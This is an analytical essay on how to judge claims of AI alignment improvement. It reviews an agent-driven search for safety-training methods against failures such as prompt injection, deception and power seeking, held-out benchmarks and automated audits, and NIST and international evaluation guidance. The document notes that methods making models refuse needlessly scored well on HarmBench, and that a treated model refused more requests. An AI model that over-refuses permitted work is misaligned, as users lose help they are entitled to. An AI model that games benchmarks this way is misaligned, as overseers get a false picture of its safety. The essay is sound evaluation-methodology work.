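Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark. If training had made no difference, the chance of ten wins would be about 1 in 1,000. That calculation is easier to defend than the one for OpenAI's 44 wins, because each of the ten wins came from a separately trained model, so one lucky run could have produced only one win. The wins are good evidence that the search finds methods that help with the failure it targets, but weaker evidence for any one method. The comparison with an untrained model also cannot show that these methods beat ordinary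 safety training. The held-out tests varied in difficulty. For power seeking, the test used new games from a benchmark the agents had already worked on, while for prompt injection it used a different dataset and task format.

The researchers then used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods. They acknowledge that this made it a validation set, so for the final test they used Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents scenarios to draw out bad behavior from another. The audit played no part in the selection, and the chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length. The gains on the held-out benchmark also persisted when the team applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This required new training runs, so a lucky original run can't explain the gains.

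The audit also hints at how much the leaderboard scores overstate progress. For prompt injection, where lower audit scores are better, the untrained model scored 8.7, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 2.5 and the winner 2.1. For deception, the middle method scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7. Moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top therefore brought little improvement in audit scores. Luck and overfitting would produce this pattern, but so would a real effect that levels off, and Chen and colleagues tested too few methods to distinguish these explanations.

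A gain on a single benchmark was a poor guide to broader improvement. When agents optimized only one prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 71% of the headroom on that benchmark, but −12% and 2% on two others. In a repeat of the experiment, three teams each optimized a different jailbreak benchmark. Every team raised its own score, but the winners' average change on the other measures in the suite was within 3 points of zero. Methods that made a model refuse too much also scored very well on some benchmarks. On HarmBench, methods that failed a check for needless refusals closed 80% of the headroom, compared with 29% for those that passed.

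The capability check was less strict. It rejected a method only if the trained model's confidence interval on a test fell entirely below the original model's, so drops of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. No single drop was large enough to fail the check, but ten out of ten are hard to attribute to noise, even though the comparisons share the same 200 prompts and only five original models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". The blog version's description of the methods as "largely preserving" general capability is closer to the evidence than the abstract's "preserving general capability".

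The study repeated some experiments much more than others. To test whether starting from a human researcher's idea helps, the team ran 30 searches with such an idea and 30 without, and found similar performance. To test which parts of the agents' setup mattered, it ran each version once and called the results suggestive.

A prediction for an eleventh failure is missing. The ten results in the table average 59%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 43% to 75%. The prediction interval for an eleventh runs from about 5% to the maximum of 100%. Even that may be optimistic, because the researchers chose failures with good public benchmarks and models with plenty of room to improve.

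### What current guidance covers

Official advice on AI evaluation has improved quickly, but most of it concerns how to measure a finished model. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft guidelines for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. A separate NIST statistical report distinguishes a benchmark's own questions from the wider population of similar questions. This distinction could also apply to a suite of evaluations, but NIST's population consists of questions, not benchmarks.

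In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from countries including the United States and the United Kingdom, built on the NIST draft. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting uncertainty, running several trials per item, calculating in advance how many items are needed and keeping full logs. It also calls it best practice to preregister, that is, to agree on the experiments and draft the report before work on the model begins.

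It also asks evaluators to adjust their prompts and settings on one set of items and report results on another, citing a protocol from the UK AI Security Institute. It suggests starting with 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. This guards against overfitting to particular questions, but not against overfitting to a benchmark's format, which occurred in the single-benchmark searches.

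The network's guide does not cover how to interpret results, and it excludes evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways. Both subjects matter a great deal for alignment claims, and most of the 53 evaluations in the OpenAI study are of the excluded kind. The guide's intended readers are third-party evaluators, who usually receive a finished model and cannot retrain it.

Researchers' advice has similar limits. Miller gives formulas for comparing two models on one evaluation, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this approach to many models. But a claim of broad alignment improvement compares two models on many evaluations. The most relevant tools for that are the partial conjunction test, introduced to language processing in 2017, and hierarchical models such as the UK institute's HiBayES. A newer NIST draft,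 described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), helps organizations assemble a set of tests suited to their needs. That is useful, but choosing tests is a different problem from deciding what to conclude from 44 gains out of 53.

### When repeated training costs too much

The main answer to the cost objection is to repeat the experiment at a smaller scale. At 30 minutes per run, four runs each of a method and a compute-matched baseline would take only four hours on one of the processors that Chen and colleagues used. A company could do this with a small model, then train a large one once. If the gain were consistent across the small runs and similar in size in the large one, the claim about the method would be much more credible, although the small runs could not show how much results vary among large models.

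Companies also have to choose between repeating a run and changing its setup. The OpenAI team used its extra runs to test different training conversations and a different reward. This was a good use of computation because it ruled out explanations that exact repeats could not have. A team that has enough computation for only one run per arm can still publish a strong claim about the models it trained.

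### When evaluations have to stay private

A company can publish its test scores even if it keeps some of the test items secret. It may have good reasons for secrecy, since later models might train on published items, and items from real conversations raise privacy concerns. But a row labeled "internal deception test 3", with the number of items, the type of grader, the baseline, the gain and the interval, reveals almost nothing about the questions. To prove that it chose its list of tests in advance, the company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list before training and reveal the names later.

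Scores alone don't show whether the questions are good, so an outside auditor might need to inspect them or run new ones on both the treated model and the baseline. NIST runs a program in which developers test models on data they cannot see, but it initially covers only image analysis (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). An equivalent for alignment would need realistic conversations and tasks, which are harder to write and grade.

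### The OpenAI headline in three sentences

In their blog post, Jagadeesh and colleagues write that the treated model improved on 44 out of 53 benchmarks. They leave the counts of significant improvements and regressions to the paper. With the published figures, the strongest defensible version of each claim would be something like this:

- **Model claim:** The treated model scored higher than a compute-matched baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations, with a mean gain of 9.1 points across all 53, 30 significant improvements and 3 significant regressions, and it also refused more requests.
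- **Method claim:** In one training run each, three versions of the trait training raised most of the scores reported for them, while the same conversations with a generic helpfulness reward brought no significant gain on ten evaluations, which suggests that the trait reward improves alignment scores for models trained from this starting point.
- **General claim:** Rewarding good conduct in health conversations alone raised scores on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, so the benefit can carry over to other subjects, but the gain on a new evaluation could plausibly be anywhere from about −10 to +28 points.

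The model claim includes refusals because they affect what the higher scores mean. The method claim uses the word "suggests" because the study reports no repeated runs, and it covers only one starting point because every model in these comparisons began there. The range in the general claim is a rough reconstruction that could be improved with the full table of 53 results.
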